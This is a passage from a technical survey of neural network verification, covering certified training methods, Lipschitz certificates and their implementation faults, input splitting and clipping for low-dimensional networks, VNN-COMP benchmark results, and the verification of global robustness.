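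At 2/255, the consistency method verified the fewest images, partly because its network made more mistakes. It had an advantage at larger radii, where it kept far more ReLUs stable, but its verified share still fell from 42% to 7.5%. At 8/255, 25.3% of images withstood an attack, so many unverified images may have been robust. The average times stop rising because they include counterexamples that were found quickly.

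A comparison at similar clean accuracy is fairer. For networks of this size with about 69% clean accuracy, trained and tested at 2/255, the share of images verified was 46.0% with the consistency method, 44.5% with the stability penalty and 38.5% with TRADES. At 75% clean accuracy, the gap between the first two methods was much larger, with 33.0% verified for the consistency method and 1.5% for the stability penalty.

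A high share of stable ReLUs isn't enough for verification if the network is large. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the consistency method kept 47.8% of ReLUs stable in a network with about 4,800, and α,β-CROWN verified 60.1% of images within two minutes each. In a network with about 48,000 ReLUs, 52.5% were stable, but α,β-CROWN verified no images because nearly 23,000 ReLUs were still unstable. For the same network at a radius of 0.1, 92.1% of ReLUs were stable and α,β-CROWN verified 96.6% of images.

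### Training on interval bounds

Interval-bound training makes the verifier's bounds part of the training objective. For each training image, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on the difference between the correct class's score and each other class's score. Training minimises the classification loss computed from these lower bounds, usually starting with a small ball and gradually enlarging it.

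This loss can be small only if the computed output intervals are narrow. Training therefore tends to reduce the absolute values of the weights, which determine how fast the intervals widen, and to move pre-activations away from zero. Bounds that are quick to compute then become tight, and fewer ReLUs need splitting. However, small weights also limit how sharply the network can distinguish similar images. Chen and colleagues add that many such training methods switch off more neurons, which often lowers clean accuracy.

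Errors in the bounds also cause unnecessary changes to the network during training. In the earlier two-layer example, interval arithmetic gave [−0.05, 0.35] for a pre-activation whose true range was [0.05, 0.25]. If that pre-activation were the difference between two scores, the label would be safe throughout the ball, but training would still change the network because the computed lower bound is negative.

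Tighter relaxations would avoid some of these unnecessary changes, but they consistently give worse results in training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites an explanation from earlier work, that tighter bounds can make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise.

Recent methods instead soften the interval loss by combining it with adversarial training. MTL-IBP minimises

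α × interval loss + (1 − α) × loss under attack

so a smaller α puts less weight on the interval bounds. SABR computes interval bounds over a smaller box around an input found by an attack. AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" on attacked images, and adds the interval loss. None of these combined losses is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, so a complete verifier must check each image after training.

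The table gives results for CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier proves that the network gives the correct label throughout the ball. The first three rows are configurations of existing methods that Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos retuned in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). Ladner and colleagues describe the competition networks in a 2026 benchmark. All have the same basic seven-layer design, with a separate network for each radius.

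| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds alone | 69.2% | 56.0% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| SABR | 80.2% | 64.4% | 54.9% | 35.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| MTL-IBP, competition networks | 83.5% | 66.0% | 57.2% | 35.5% |

For the competition networks, quadrupling the radius lowered clean accuracy by 26 points and certified accuracy by 31. The combined methods clearly improved on interval bounds alone at 2/255, but at 8/255 all five certified accuracies were within one point of each other. A 2021 version of plain interval training had already reached 35.0% at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, apart from small gains.

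Even these figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's common practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test images. When they chose the settings using separate images, the results were worse in almost every comparison.

### Certificates from a Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. Let g be the difference between the score of the predicted class and that of a rival. It has Lipschitz constant at most K if, for every pair of inputs,

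|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖

If g(x) = m, then g stays positive at every distance from x below m/K, because it can't fall by m over a shorter distance. With m = 1.2 and K = 2, this rival can't overtake the predicted class within a radius of 0.6. The certified radius is the smallest such radius over all rivals. The runner-up doesn't always determine it, since a rival with a larger margin of 1.5 but K = 3 would reduce the radius to 0.5.

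Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, derive K from the weight matrices. Multiplying by a matrix M can stretch the Euclidean distance between two inputs by at most a factor called its operator norm, ‖M‖. A ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, whether it is stable or unstable. For a network with n matrices, this gives

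K = ‖M₁‖ × … × ‖Mₙ₋₁‖ × ‖the difference between the two classes' rows in Mₙ‖

The program computes K once for each pair of classes. After that, checking an image at any radius takes one run of the network and a few comparisons. The bound on g holds over the whole input space, but each certificate covers only a ball around one image, and the size of the ball depends on the margin at that image.

The method works very well on the earlier two-ReLU network, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its first matrix has an operator norm of √2 and its output weights have length √2, so K = 2. At (0.75, 0.25) the output is 1.5, which is 0.9 below the limit of 2.4, so the certified radius is 0.9/2 = 0.45, with no splitting needed. This radius is exact for Euclidean distance because f reaches 2.4 at (1.2, 0.25), which is 0.45 away.

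The product can also be far too large. If two identical neurons compute ReLU(x) and the network subtracts one from the other, the output is always zero, but the product is K = √2 × √2 = 2. In deep networks, such overestimates multiply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that global Lipschitz constants are often much too loose.

Useful certificates therefore require special training or a special architecture. Enlarging the output weights doesn't help, because doubling them doubles both the margin m and K. Training has to increase m relative to K, which limits how sharply the scores can change between similar images of different classes.

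The choice of distance also matters. In 3,072 dimensions, a Euclidean ball of radius 0.6 contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.6/√3072, or about 2.8/255. Covering an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 requires a Euclidean radius of about 1.74.

Some architectures keep the Lipschitz constant small by design. If each score has a constant of 1, the difference between two scores has a constant of at most 2, as in the example with m = 1.2. Melis and colleagues compare their method with SortNet, an architecture of this kind without ReLUs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy was 40.4%, higher than that of any interval-trained network in the table, and its clean accuracy was 54.8%. But at 2/255, its certified accuracy was only 56.9% and its clean accuracy 67.7%, both well below those of the combined interval methods.

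SortNet also did worse than AD-CERT on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. At a radius of 1/255, SortNet had a certified accuracy of 18.2% and a clean accuracy of 25.7%, compared with 28.2% and 40.1% for AD-CERT. SortNet's advantage on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 doesn't extend to this harder dataset, at least at the smaller radius.

### Faults in a Lipschitz certifier

A Lipschitz certificate is simple to check in theory, but Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make an existing implementation certify predictions that were not robust.

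The first fault affected networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in the last. These changes cancel out, so the network's behaviour and its true Lipschitz constants stayed essentially the same, but the program computed constants that were far too small. It certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of these certified images.

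The second fault was in the final comparison. The program certified any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, even though a tiny change could then decide the label. Someone who knew the weights could search for an input that produced such an output. The third fault was rounding, which could reduce the Lipschitz constant of a network with tiny weights to zero.

The underlying method also had a weakness, because such certifiers often estimate operator norms by power iteration, which repeatedly applies a matrix to a vector and measures how much the vector stretches. This estimate can be lower than the true norm, so it isn't a safe upper bound.

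Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code. Their program uses exact fractions and a slower but sound method for bounding the norms. The proof covers the certifier's code as well as the mathematics, though they acknowledge some floating-point issues remain.

### How much accuracy a larger radius costs

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, networks trained with the combined interval methods had higher clean and certified accuracy than networks trained with the 2018 stability penalty or networks with 80% of their ReLUs replaced. The consistency method verified only 7.5% of images at this radius. These studies used different architectures, verifiers and time limits, so small differences mean little, but the interval methods lead by a wide margin. On MNIST at 0.3, AD-CERT reached 94.0% certified accuracy with 98.9% clean accuracy, compared with 80.7%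 and 97.3% for the stability penalty.

Melis and colleagues' results help separate the accuracy lost by making a network robust from the further accuracy lost by making it verifiable. Their adversarially trained teachers had clean accuracies of 88.7% at radius 2/255 and 73.6% at 8/255. The verifier could not certify either teacher on any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. The AD-CERT networks with the same architecture were 9.5 points less accurate than their teachers at 2/255 and 19.9 points less accurate at 8/255. Making the network verifiable therefore reduced accuracy by about twice as much at the larger radius, on top of the 15-point gap between the teachers.

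A better verifier would help mainly at the smaller radius. For the competition networks, Ladner and colleagues report that 6.6% of queries timed out at 2/255 and 1.3% at 8/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. If all of these queries had ended in a proof, certified accuracy would have risen to 72.6% at 2/255 and 36.8% at 8/255. A better verifier could help more with a wider network at 2/255, which had a clean accuracy of 85.4% and a certified accuracy of only 60.3%, because 14.3% of its queries timed out.

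At a radius of 8/255, most of the remaining gain would have to come from training a more robust network. Even the teacher, which was not trained to be verifiable, withstood attacks on only 42.0% of images. A ball of this radius is also small compared with the whole pixel space, which is an ℓ∞ ball about 16 times as wide.

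## Why can whole-domain properties be proved for networks with few inputs?

Nearly all the ReLUs in a well-used network are unstable over its whole input space, which makes whole-domain properties the hardest to prove for image classifiers. But when a network has about six inputs or fewer, verifiers regularly prove properties over very large regions, and sometimes over the entire domain. They split the region into small boxes and prove the property in each one, which is practical because it takes relatively few boxes to cover a region when there are few inputs.

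### Splitting the input region

In input splitting, the verifier cuts the box in two along one coordinate and computes new bounds for each part. If a part is still undecided, the verifier cuts it again. The pre-activation intervals are narrower in a smaller box, so some ReLUs become stable and the relaxations of the others become tighter.

The earlier two-ReLU network, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has a true maximum of 2 on the unit square. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 2.5, so it can't prove that f ≤ 2.2 in one step. Three cuts are enough:

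| x₁ | x₂ | Range of x₁ − x₂ | Upper bound on f | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | 2.5 | Cut x₁ at 0.5 |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] | [−1, 0.5] | 1.67 | Proved |
| [0.5, 1] | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | 2.33 | Cut x₂ at 0.5 |
| [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] | 2 | Proved |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 2.25 | Cut x₁ at 0.75 |
| [0.5, 0.75] | [0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 0.25] | 1.83 | Proved |
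| [0.75, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [−0.25, 0.5] | 2.17 | Proved |

The second ReLU becomes stable in only one of the four final boxes. It remains unstable in the other three, but its triangle is small enough for the proof to succeed.

A smaller margin requires smaller boxes. In a square box of side s with a corner at (1, 1), the upper bound is 2 + s/2, so proving f ≤ 2.2 requires s ≤ 0.4 and proving f ≤ 2.02 requires s ≤ 0.04. Although f ≤ 2 is true, input splitting with this relaxation never proves it, because the upper bound exceeds 2 in every box that contains this corner. Splitting once on whether the unstable ReLU is on or off proves f ≤ 2.

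Many tools therefore use both kinds of splitting. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks, while CORA splits both at the same time.

### How the number of boxes grows with dimension

Splitting the range of one input tightens a neuron's bounds less when the network has more inputs. Suppose a first-layer neuron gives equal weight to d inputs that all have the same range. Halving the range of one input narrows the neuron's pre-activation interval by a fraction 1/(2d), which is 10% for five inputs but only 0.016% for 3,072.

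To halve the interval, the verifier has to halve the range of every input, which produces 2^d boxes for d inputs. That is 32 boxes for five inputs and about 10⁹²⁵ for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. Dividing each range into ten parts produces 100 boxes for two inputs, a million for six and 10³⁰ for thirty. A verifier that processes tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU needs at most 100 batches for a million boxes.

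These counts assume a uniform grid. A real verifier needs fewer boxes because it splits the most influential coordinates first and stops splitting a box once the property is proved there. This helps less with images if the output depends a little on each of many pixels.

The same arithmetic rules out covering the pixel space with certified balls. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 is a box with sides of 16/255, or about 0.063. It fills about one millionth of a five-dimensional unit cube, and 16⁵ = 1,048,576 such balls cover the cube. But it fills only about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴ of the space of CIFAR-10 images. Certifying a ball around each of the dataset's 60,000 images would cover at most about 10⁻³⁶⁸⁹ of that space. Even a ball of radius 0.25, far larger than any in common use, fills only 10⁻⁹²⁵ of it.

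Most of that space is noise, where nobody needs a guarantee. Froese and colleagues note that researchers often assume real data lies near a surface of much lower dimension within it. If someone could describe that surface mathematically, a verifier could split along it and have far fewer pieces to check.

### Few inputs also limit the activation patterns

In a network with two inputs, each first-layer ReLU switches on or off along a line in the input plane. One line divides the plane into two pieces. If a second line crosses the first, the crossing splits the second line into two parts, and each part cuts an existing piece in two, making four pieces. A third line crosses the others at most twice, so it has at most three parts and adds at most three pieces. A fourth adds at most four more. Four ReLUs can therefore produce at most 2 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 11 activation patterns, fewer than the 2⁴ =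 16 possible combinations of on and off.

With d inputs, one layer of n ReLUs has at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

patterns, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n ReLUs. For n = 300 and d = 5, this is about 2 × 10¹⁰, compared with 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns. When there are at least as many inputs as ReLUs, the formula gives 2ⁿ, so the number of inputs no longer limits the count.

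The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 300 ReLUs, arranged in six layers of 50. Within each region where the earlier layers are linear, the next layer's pre-activations are linear functions of the five inputs, so that layer can divide the region into at most 2.4 million smaller ones. Multiplying over six layers gives at most about 2 × 10³⁸ activation patterns, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ but still far too many to check without pruning.

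### Complexity results for a fixed number of inputs

Verification is hard in general, but the difficulty changes if the number of inputs is fixed. For a network with ℓ layers, including the output layer, and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the number of linear pieces grows no faster than

n^((ℓ − 1)d)

A program can list these pieces and solve a small problem on each. Froese and colleagues point out that this takes polynomial time when d and ℓ are both fixed. The program can determine, for example, whether any input gives a positive output, without restricting the inputs to a box.

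Polynomial time can still be very slow if the exponent is large. For one hidden layer and five inputs, the count grows like n⁵, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies it by 32. A running time such as 2^d × n would be much better, because d affects only the constant factor and doubling the number of neurons would only double the time. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) defines the general case, calling a problem fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time f(d) multiplied by a fixed power of the problem's size, where f may be any function.

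Froese and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, verification is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, d. This had been an open problem at a 2025 conference on learning theory. Their proof starts from a graph whose vertices are each given one of k colours, and asks whether one vertex of each colour can be chosen so that all k are connected to each other. With n vertices, trying every combination takes about n^k steps, and researchers expect no method to do fundamentally better. Froese and colleagues encode this problem in a network with one hidden layer and a number of inputs proportional to k. If a verifier's running time did not raise the network's size to a power that grows with d, it could solve the graph problem much faster than expected.

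Bournez and colleagues showed with single-input networks that a small number of inputs guarantees a polynomial-time method only if the depth is also limited.

One of the easier whole-domain questions is whether a network is injective, meaning that no two inputs produce the same output. For a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, an algorithm can decide this with a running time of (d + 1)^d multiplied by a polynomial in n. The exponent of n therefore doesn't depend on d, and with five inputs the first factor is only 7,776. Froese and colleagues show that this advantage disappears for deeper networks.

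### Results from the verification competition

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, includes both large input regions for networks with few inputs and small balls around images. Each benchmark's proposer sets a time limit for each query, and these limits normally add up to no more than six hours per benchmark. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, with or without a GPU. In 2025 and 2026, tools earned no extra points for finishing early.

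The table shows the best results in both years, leaving out two tools whose answers are in doubt. A query is settled if the tool proved it or refuted it with a counterexample. The 2025 figures come from Kaulen and colleagues and the 2026 figures from Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Region | Effective input dimension | Parameters | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
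| ACAS Xu | Large boxes of flight states | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| cersyve | Whole bounded state space | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| TLL | The whole square [−2, 2]² | 2 | 17,000–67 million | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Large sets of drone states | 6 | 275 | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pixel balls | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet | Pixel balls | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 87.5% | 89.0% |
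| Vision transformers | Pixel balls, radius 1/255 | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 62.5% | 61.5% |

In 2026, α,β-CROWN decided all 310 queries in the four benchmarks with few inputs, proving 233 and refuting 77. Some of the TLL networks have tens of millions of parameters, but all of them have only two inputs and a special structure built from a limited number of linear functions. The vision transformers are about a thousand times smaller than the largest TLL networks, but α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their queries undecided.

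The two omitted tools reported higher scores on image benchmarks. In 2025, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries. One of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, and 19 of the 190 answers conflicted with counterexamples when the organisers allowed a tiny rounding tolerance. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, including at least 77 that α,β-CROWN could not settle. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound tools, because its designers removed most queries with counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

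Comparing the two years gives only a rough measure of progress, because some queries changed. For example, the number of false TLL properties fell from 17 to 12.

### Why splitting makes the difference

The baseline tool SuperSimple helps show how much the results depend on splitting. It searches for counterexamples with an attack and then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, without splitting anything. In 2026 it proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties and none of the six true cersyve properties, so linear bounds without splitting are often too loose for these regions, even with few inputs. Tools that split could prove all of these properties within the time limit.

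Agate, a tool still under development, combined input splitting with interval arithmetic, which gives very loose bounds. It proved 85 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties but none on MetaRoom, a benchmark of camera images with 5,376 inputs. It also proved none on cersyve, which has few inputs, so splitting with such loose bounds does not always work even when there are few inputs.

Whole-domain properties can also be proved for some networks with many inputs. The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes random logic puzzles as networks with 2 to 100 inputs, each ranging over [0, 1]. In 2026, four tools settled all 100 queries, including 50 proofs. The largest of these networks has only 35,000 parameters and a single hidden layer with a simple structure. Splitting ReLUs can be enough to verify such a network, whereas halving each of 100 inputs once would produce about 10³⁰ boxes.

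### The image results are not rates for typical images

The image benchmarks exclude easy queries. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks leave out images that CROWN, a fast method without splitting, could already verify. They include some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the queries on CIFAR-100, to catch unsound tools. The vision transformer queries leave out images that were easy to verify and images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. A score of 80% on CIFAR-100 therefore doesn't mean that a verifier can settle 80% of all CIFAR-100 images.

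Another 2026 benchmark shows how much the selection of queries affects the results. It uses six certifiably trained networks, including the CIFAR-10 networks from the previous section. With up to 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the 60,000 test queries. The benchmark's designer then chose 60 queries, of which 18 had timed out and 18 had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. In the competition, with an average limit of about six minutes, α,β-CROWN settled only 63% of them.

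Selection therefore partly explains the contrast between image networks and low-dimensional networks. The networks also differ in architecture and training, so the competition can't isolate the effect of the number of inputs. But the low-dimensional regions do cover much or all of the domain, far more than the tiny pixel balls cover.

### Collision avoidance and safety certificates

The ACAS Xu queries once took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds each. PyRAT proved each of the first 46 in less than three seconds. A year earlier, on a machine without a GPU, it had needed about 10 to 27 seconds for many of the same queries. The GPU likely contributed to the improvement because it can bound separate boxes in parallel, but the tool also changed.

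Each network in the cersyve benchmark combines a safety certificate with a model of the system, the controller and the safety constraints, so that a standard verifier can handle them as one network. The benchmark provides a pre-trained and a fine-tuned certificate for each control task. In both years, six of the 12 queries were true and six were false, so a verifier can also find faults in a certificate before anyone relies on it.

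The LSNC-ReLU benchmark concerns the stability of a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. The drone's state has six variables, which describe its position, tilt and rates of movement. The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state and works somewhat like energy. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step from every state where V < c, apart from the target, then under standard technical conditions a drone that starts in this set of states stays in it and eventually settles at the target.

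The margin shrinks to zero at the target, where V can't fall further, so boxes would have to become smaller and smaller near it. The benchmark's queries instead cover rings of the form c₁ < V(x) < c₂, which leave out the target.

The result applies to the model in the query, not directly to a physical drone. In this benchmark, the model of the drone's motion is a small neural network trained to approximate the equations of motion. A proof does not bound the error in that approximation.

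### What a low-dimensional proof still costs

Even a network with six inputs and 275 parameters can be too hard for most verifiers. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 LSNC-ReLU queries, with time limits averaging less than 30 seconds per query. No other tool proved any of the 68 true properties. Vibecheck, a new entrant, came second overall. Its developers built it over two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

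The amount of computation depends partly on the number of boxes. If a property's margin is half as large, the boxes may need to be half as wide, which multiplies their number by up to 2⁶ = 64 in six dimensions. *Clip-and-Verify* describes a way to reduce this number that is now part of α,β-CROWN. The method discards the parts of a box where the existing bounds already prove the property, and continues with a smaller box.

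The two-ReLU network shows how this works. Over the unit square, the triangle relaxation gives f ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5. A counterexample to f ≤ 2.2 would have to satisfy

1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ > 1.7

Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ would have to be greater than 0.8. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ would have to be greater than 0.4. The verifier can therefore shrink the square to the box [0.8, 1] × [0.4, 1], which has 12% of the square's area. In this box x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.2, 0.6], and the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 2.15. This bound completes the proof without any cuts, whereas ordinary input splitting needed three.

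Let D be the amount by which the linear bound misses the required value at the worst corner of the box, and let aᵢ be the coefficient of input i. After this step, called relaxed clipping, the remaining range for input i is at most D/|aᵢ| wide. In the example, D = 2.5 − 2.2 = 0.3, so the remaining widths are 0.3/1.5 = 0.2 and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

Clipping works best with few inputs because, by the formula, it shortens an input's range only if that input alone can change the bound by more than D. With six equally important inputs, each accounts for a sixth of the bound's total variation over the box, but with 3,072 that share falls to about 0.03%, and clipping removes nothing unless the proof has almost succeeded already.

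A second method, complete clipping, uses the linear constraint directly to tighten the bounds on individual neurons. For x₁ + x₂, the clipped box in the example gives a lower bound of 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, but no counterexample can reach this value because the point (0.8, 0.4) violates the constraint. The lowest value the constraint allows is 1.4, at (1, 0.4). Complete clipping can also use constraints from fixing ReLUs on or off, so it is useful for image classifiers too.

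For a single constraint, complete clipping finds the exact bound by sorting the inputs by how efficiently each one helps to satisfy the constraint. With several constraints, it handles them one at a time and gets an approximate bound. In one comparison, each round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while a standard linear programming solver with similar average error took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten iterations.

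The α,β-CROWN team reports in Kaulen and colleagues' paper that clipping reduced both the problem size and the running time by more than half when verifying Lyapunov functions. The largest reduction that *Clip-and-Verify* reports on any benchmark is 96% of the subproblems, a factor of 25. But halving the width of every box in six dimensions can multiply the number of boxes by 64, so even this reduction may not make up for a margin half as large.

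## How far has the verification of global robustness come?

The collision avoidance and stability properties in the previous section each put a condition on what happens at a single input. Global robustness compares the outputs at two inputs, and the verifier knows neither of them in advance. In its plainest form, for a domain D and a distance ε, it requires:

for all x and y in D, if ‖x − y‖∞ ≤ ε, then x and y receive the same class

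One run of the network can refute local robustness, because the label at the centre of the ball is already known. A counterexample to global robustness is a pair of close inputs with different labels, so checking it takes two runs. This makes global robustness a 2-safety property.

### Two copies of one network

The standard approach, self-composition, treats two copies of the network as one larger network that takes x and y together and returns both outputs. An ACAS Xu network with five inputs and 300 ReLUs becomes a network with ten inputs and 600 ReLUs. If U ReLUs are unstable in each copy, 2U are unstable in the pair, and the upper bound on the number of activation patterns rises from 2^U to 2^(2U). With 20 unstable ReLUs per copy, the bound rises from about a million to about a trillion.

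Input splitting is affected less, because x and y have to be close together. Cutting each of five inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes for one run of the network and 10¹⁰ pairs of boxes for two. If ε is smaller than the width of a box, only about 17 million of those pairs can contain close inputs, because the two boxes must coincide or touch.

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) shows how to turn such a problem into a standard query. The verifier searches over x and a shift t, whose coordinates lie between −ε and ε. Extra layers at the front compute x and x + t, move any value outside the domain back to its edge, and feed the results to the two copies of the network. Layers added at the end combine the outputs into one number that is non-negative exactly when the pair satisfies the property. ReLUs can compute all of this exactly,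 so an ordinary verifier that accepts such a network can search the resulting box, which has twice as many dimensions as the original input space.

### Why the plain definition fails

No classifier that uses at least two classes on a connected domain, such as a box, can satisfy the plain definition for any positive ε. In a box, a straight line connects any input labeled "cat" to any input labeled "dog", and we can follow it in steps no longer than ε. The label has to change between two consecutive points, and those two points are a counterexample.

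*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by comparing scores instead of labels. It requires every score to change by less than a fixed amount between close inputs. The label can still change where two scores are nearly equal.

Another solution uses the network's confidence. Many classifiers convert their scores s₁, …, sₘ into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class i the probability

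e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₘ))

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Because the scores change continuously, the top two are equal at the boundary between two classes, so the confidence there is at most 0.5. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires x and y to have the same label only if the confidence at x exceeds a threshold τ, whatever the confidence at y.

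This asymmetric condition can be stricter than users need. Suppose a small change to a picture changes the network's answer from "dog" with 95% confidence to "cat" with 60%. At τ = 0.8 this pair violates the condition, even though a user who discards every answer below 80% would ignore the "cat" answer. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) proposes a symmetric condition, which requires matching labels only if both confidences exceed τ.

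Their example is a classifier with one input x and the scores x and 0, so the label changes at x = 0. Its confidence exceeds 0.75 only when the scores differ by more than ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, which means x is below −1.1 or above 1.1. The asymmetric condition therefore holds for every ε up to 1.1, the distance from either confident region to the label change. The symmetric condition holds up to 2.2, the distance between the two regions.

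Raising the threshold makes both conditions easier to satisfy but protects fewer inputs. If no input in the domain reaches the threshold, both conditions hold vacuously, so proving them guarantees nothing about any answer the user would accept.

### The record from 2017 to 2024

In 2017, Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. They attributed the difference to self-composition, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and to the larger domain, which lets the solver fix fewer of them on or off. They concluded that the methods of the time seemed insufficient for global robustness, and recommended limiting the change in scores around individual inputs instead. Even local queries could be slow, and one of their 15 about an ACAS Xu network took more than ten hours on a single machine.

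Boetius and Leue argued that verifying global properties had become feasible by 2023. They cited specialised verifiers for global robustness and fairness but ran no experiments. They suggested that branch and bound benefits because trained networks use far fewer activation patterns than they could, as Hanin and Rolnick had found. Their argument showed that some global proofs were possible, but not how large a network they could cover.

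In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) looked for the lowest confidence level above which a given kind of perturbation can never change the label. Their tool, VHAGaR, tightens an upper and a lower bound on this level and can be stopped at any time. After three hours, the average gap between the bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for an earlier verifier.

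Athavale and colleagues' 2024 verifier passed two copies of the network to Marabou. Marabou can't process softmax, so they replaced it with a piecewise-linear approximation. The error in the confidence is negligible for two classes but can reach about 0.17 for three. To certify a three-class network at a confidence of 0.9, the tool therefore has to prove the property at 0.73. The 2024 paper describes its networks as having up to 50 neurons, while the 2026 paper puts the largest at 15 ReLUs.

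One of these networks classified credit applicants in Germany as good or bad risks. The verifier found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7. Above 0.75, it proved robustness at every distance tested, up to 1.

The success at large distances may be vacuous. If a distance of 1 spans the full range of every input, all pairs count as close, and one confident answer would force every input to have the same label. The counterexamples show that the network uses both labels, so in that case the property could hold above a confidence of 0.75 only because no input reaches it. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that networks with low confidence can be vacuously safe, but argue that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway.

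### Tracking the difference between two runs

Self-composition loses precision because a relaxation treats the two copies of a ReLU separately, even when their inputs are almost equal. The earlier two-ReLU network, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how much this matters. Suppose two inputs in the unit square differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. The output can then change by at most 0.2, but verifiers would compute different bounds:

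| Method | Bound on the change in f |
|---|---|
| Find the exact output range of each run and subtract | 2 |
| Link the inputs, but use a separate triangle for each copy of the unstable ReLU | 0.7 |
| Bound the difference between the two copies of each ReLU | 0.3 |
| Also split once on the sign of a difference | 0.2 |

The second method fails at pairs such as (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5). The sum x₁ + x₂ changes by 0.2, and x₁ − x₂ is zero in both runs. But the triangle relaxation allows the second ReLU to return 0.5 in one run and 0 in the other, which adds 0.5 to the bound.

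The third method uses the fact that a ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. Let d, which lies in [−0.2, 0.2], be the difference between the two values of x₁ − x₂. The ReLU's outputs then differ by at most (d + 0.2)/2. Adding the change in x₁ + x₂ gives a bound of 0.3.

The advantage grows as the inputs move closer together. At ε = 0.001, separate triangles give a bound of 0.502, because their error depends on the width of the whole square. Bounding the difference gives 0.003, close to the true maximum of 0.002.

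Athavale and colleagues presented the tool TwoSafe in June 2026. It tracks the first run, the second run and the difference between them at the same time, describing each with a zonotope. A zonotope is the set of all points you can reach from a central point by adding fixed directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. TwoSafe can compute the effect of a weighted sum on a zonotope exactly, but at an unstable ReLU it adds another direction to cover the error of its linear approximation.

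The two runs must start from a description that includes every close pair without treating the inputs as independent. For one input in [0, 1] and ε = 0.1, TwoSafe writes

x = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05a

y = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05b

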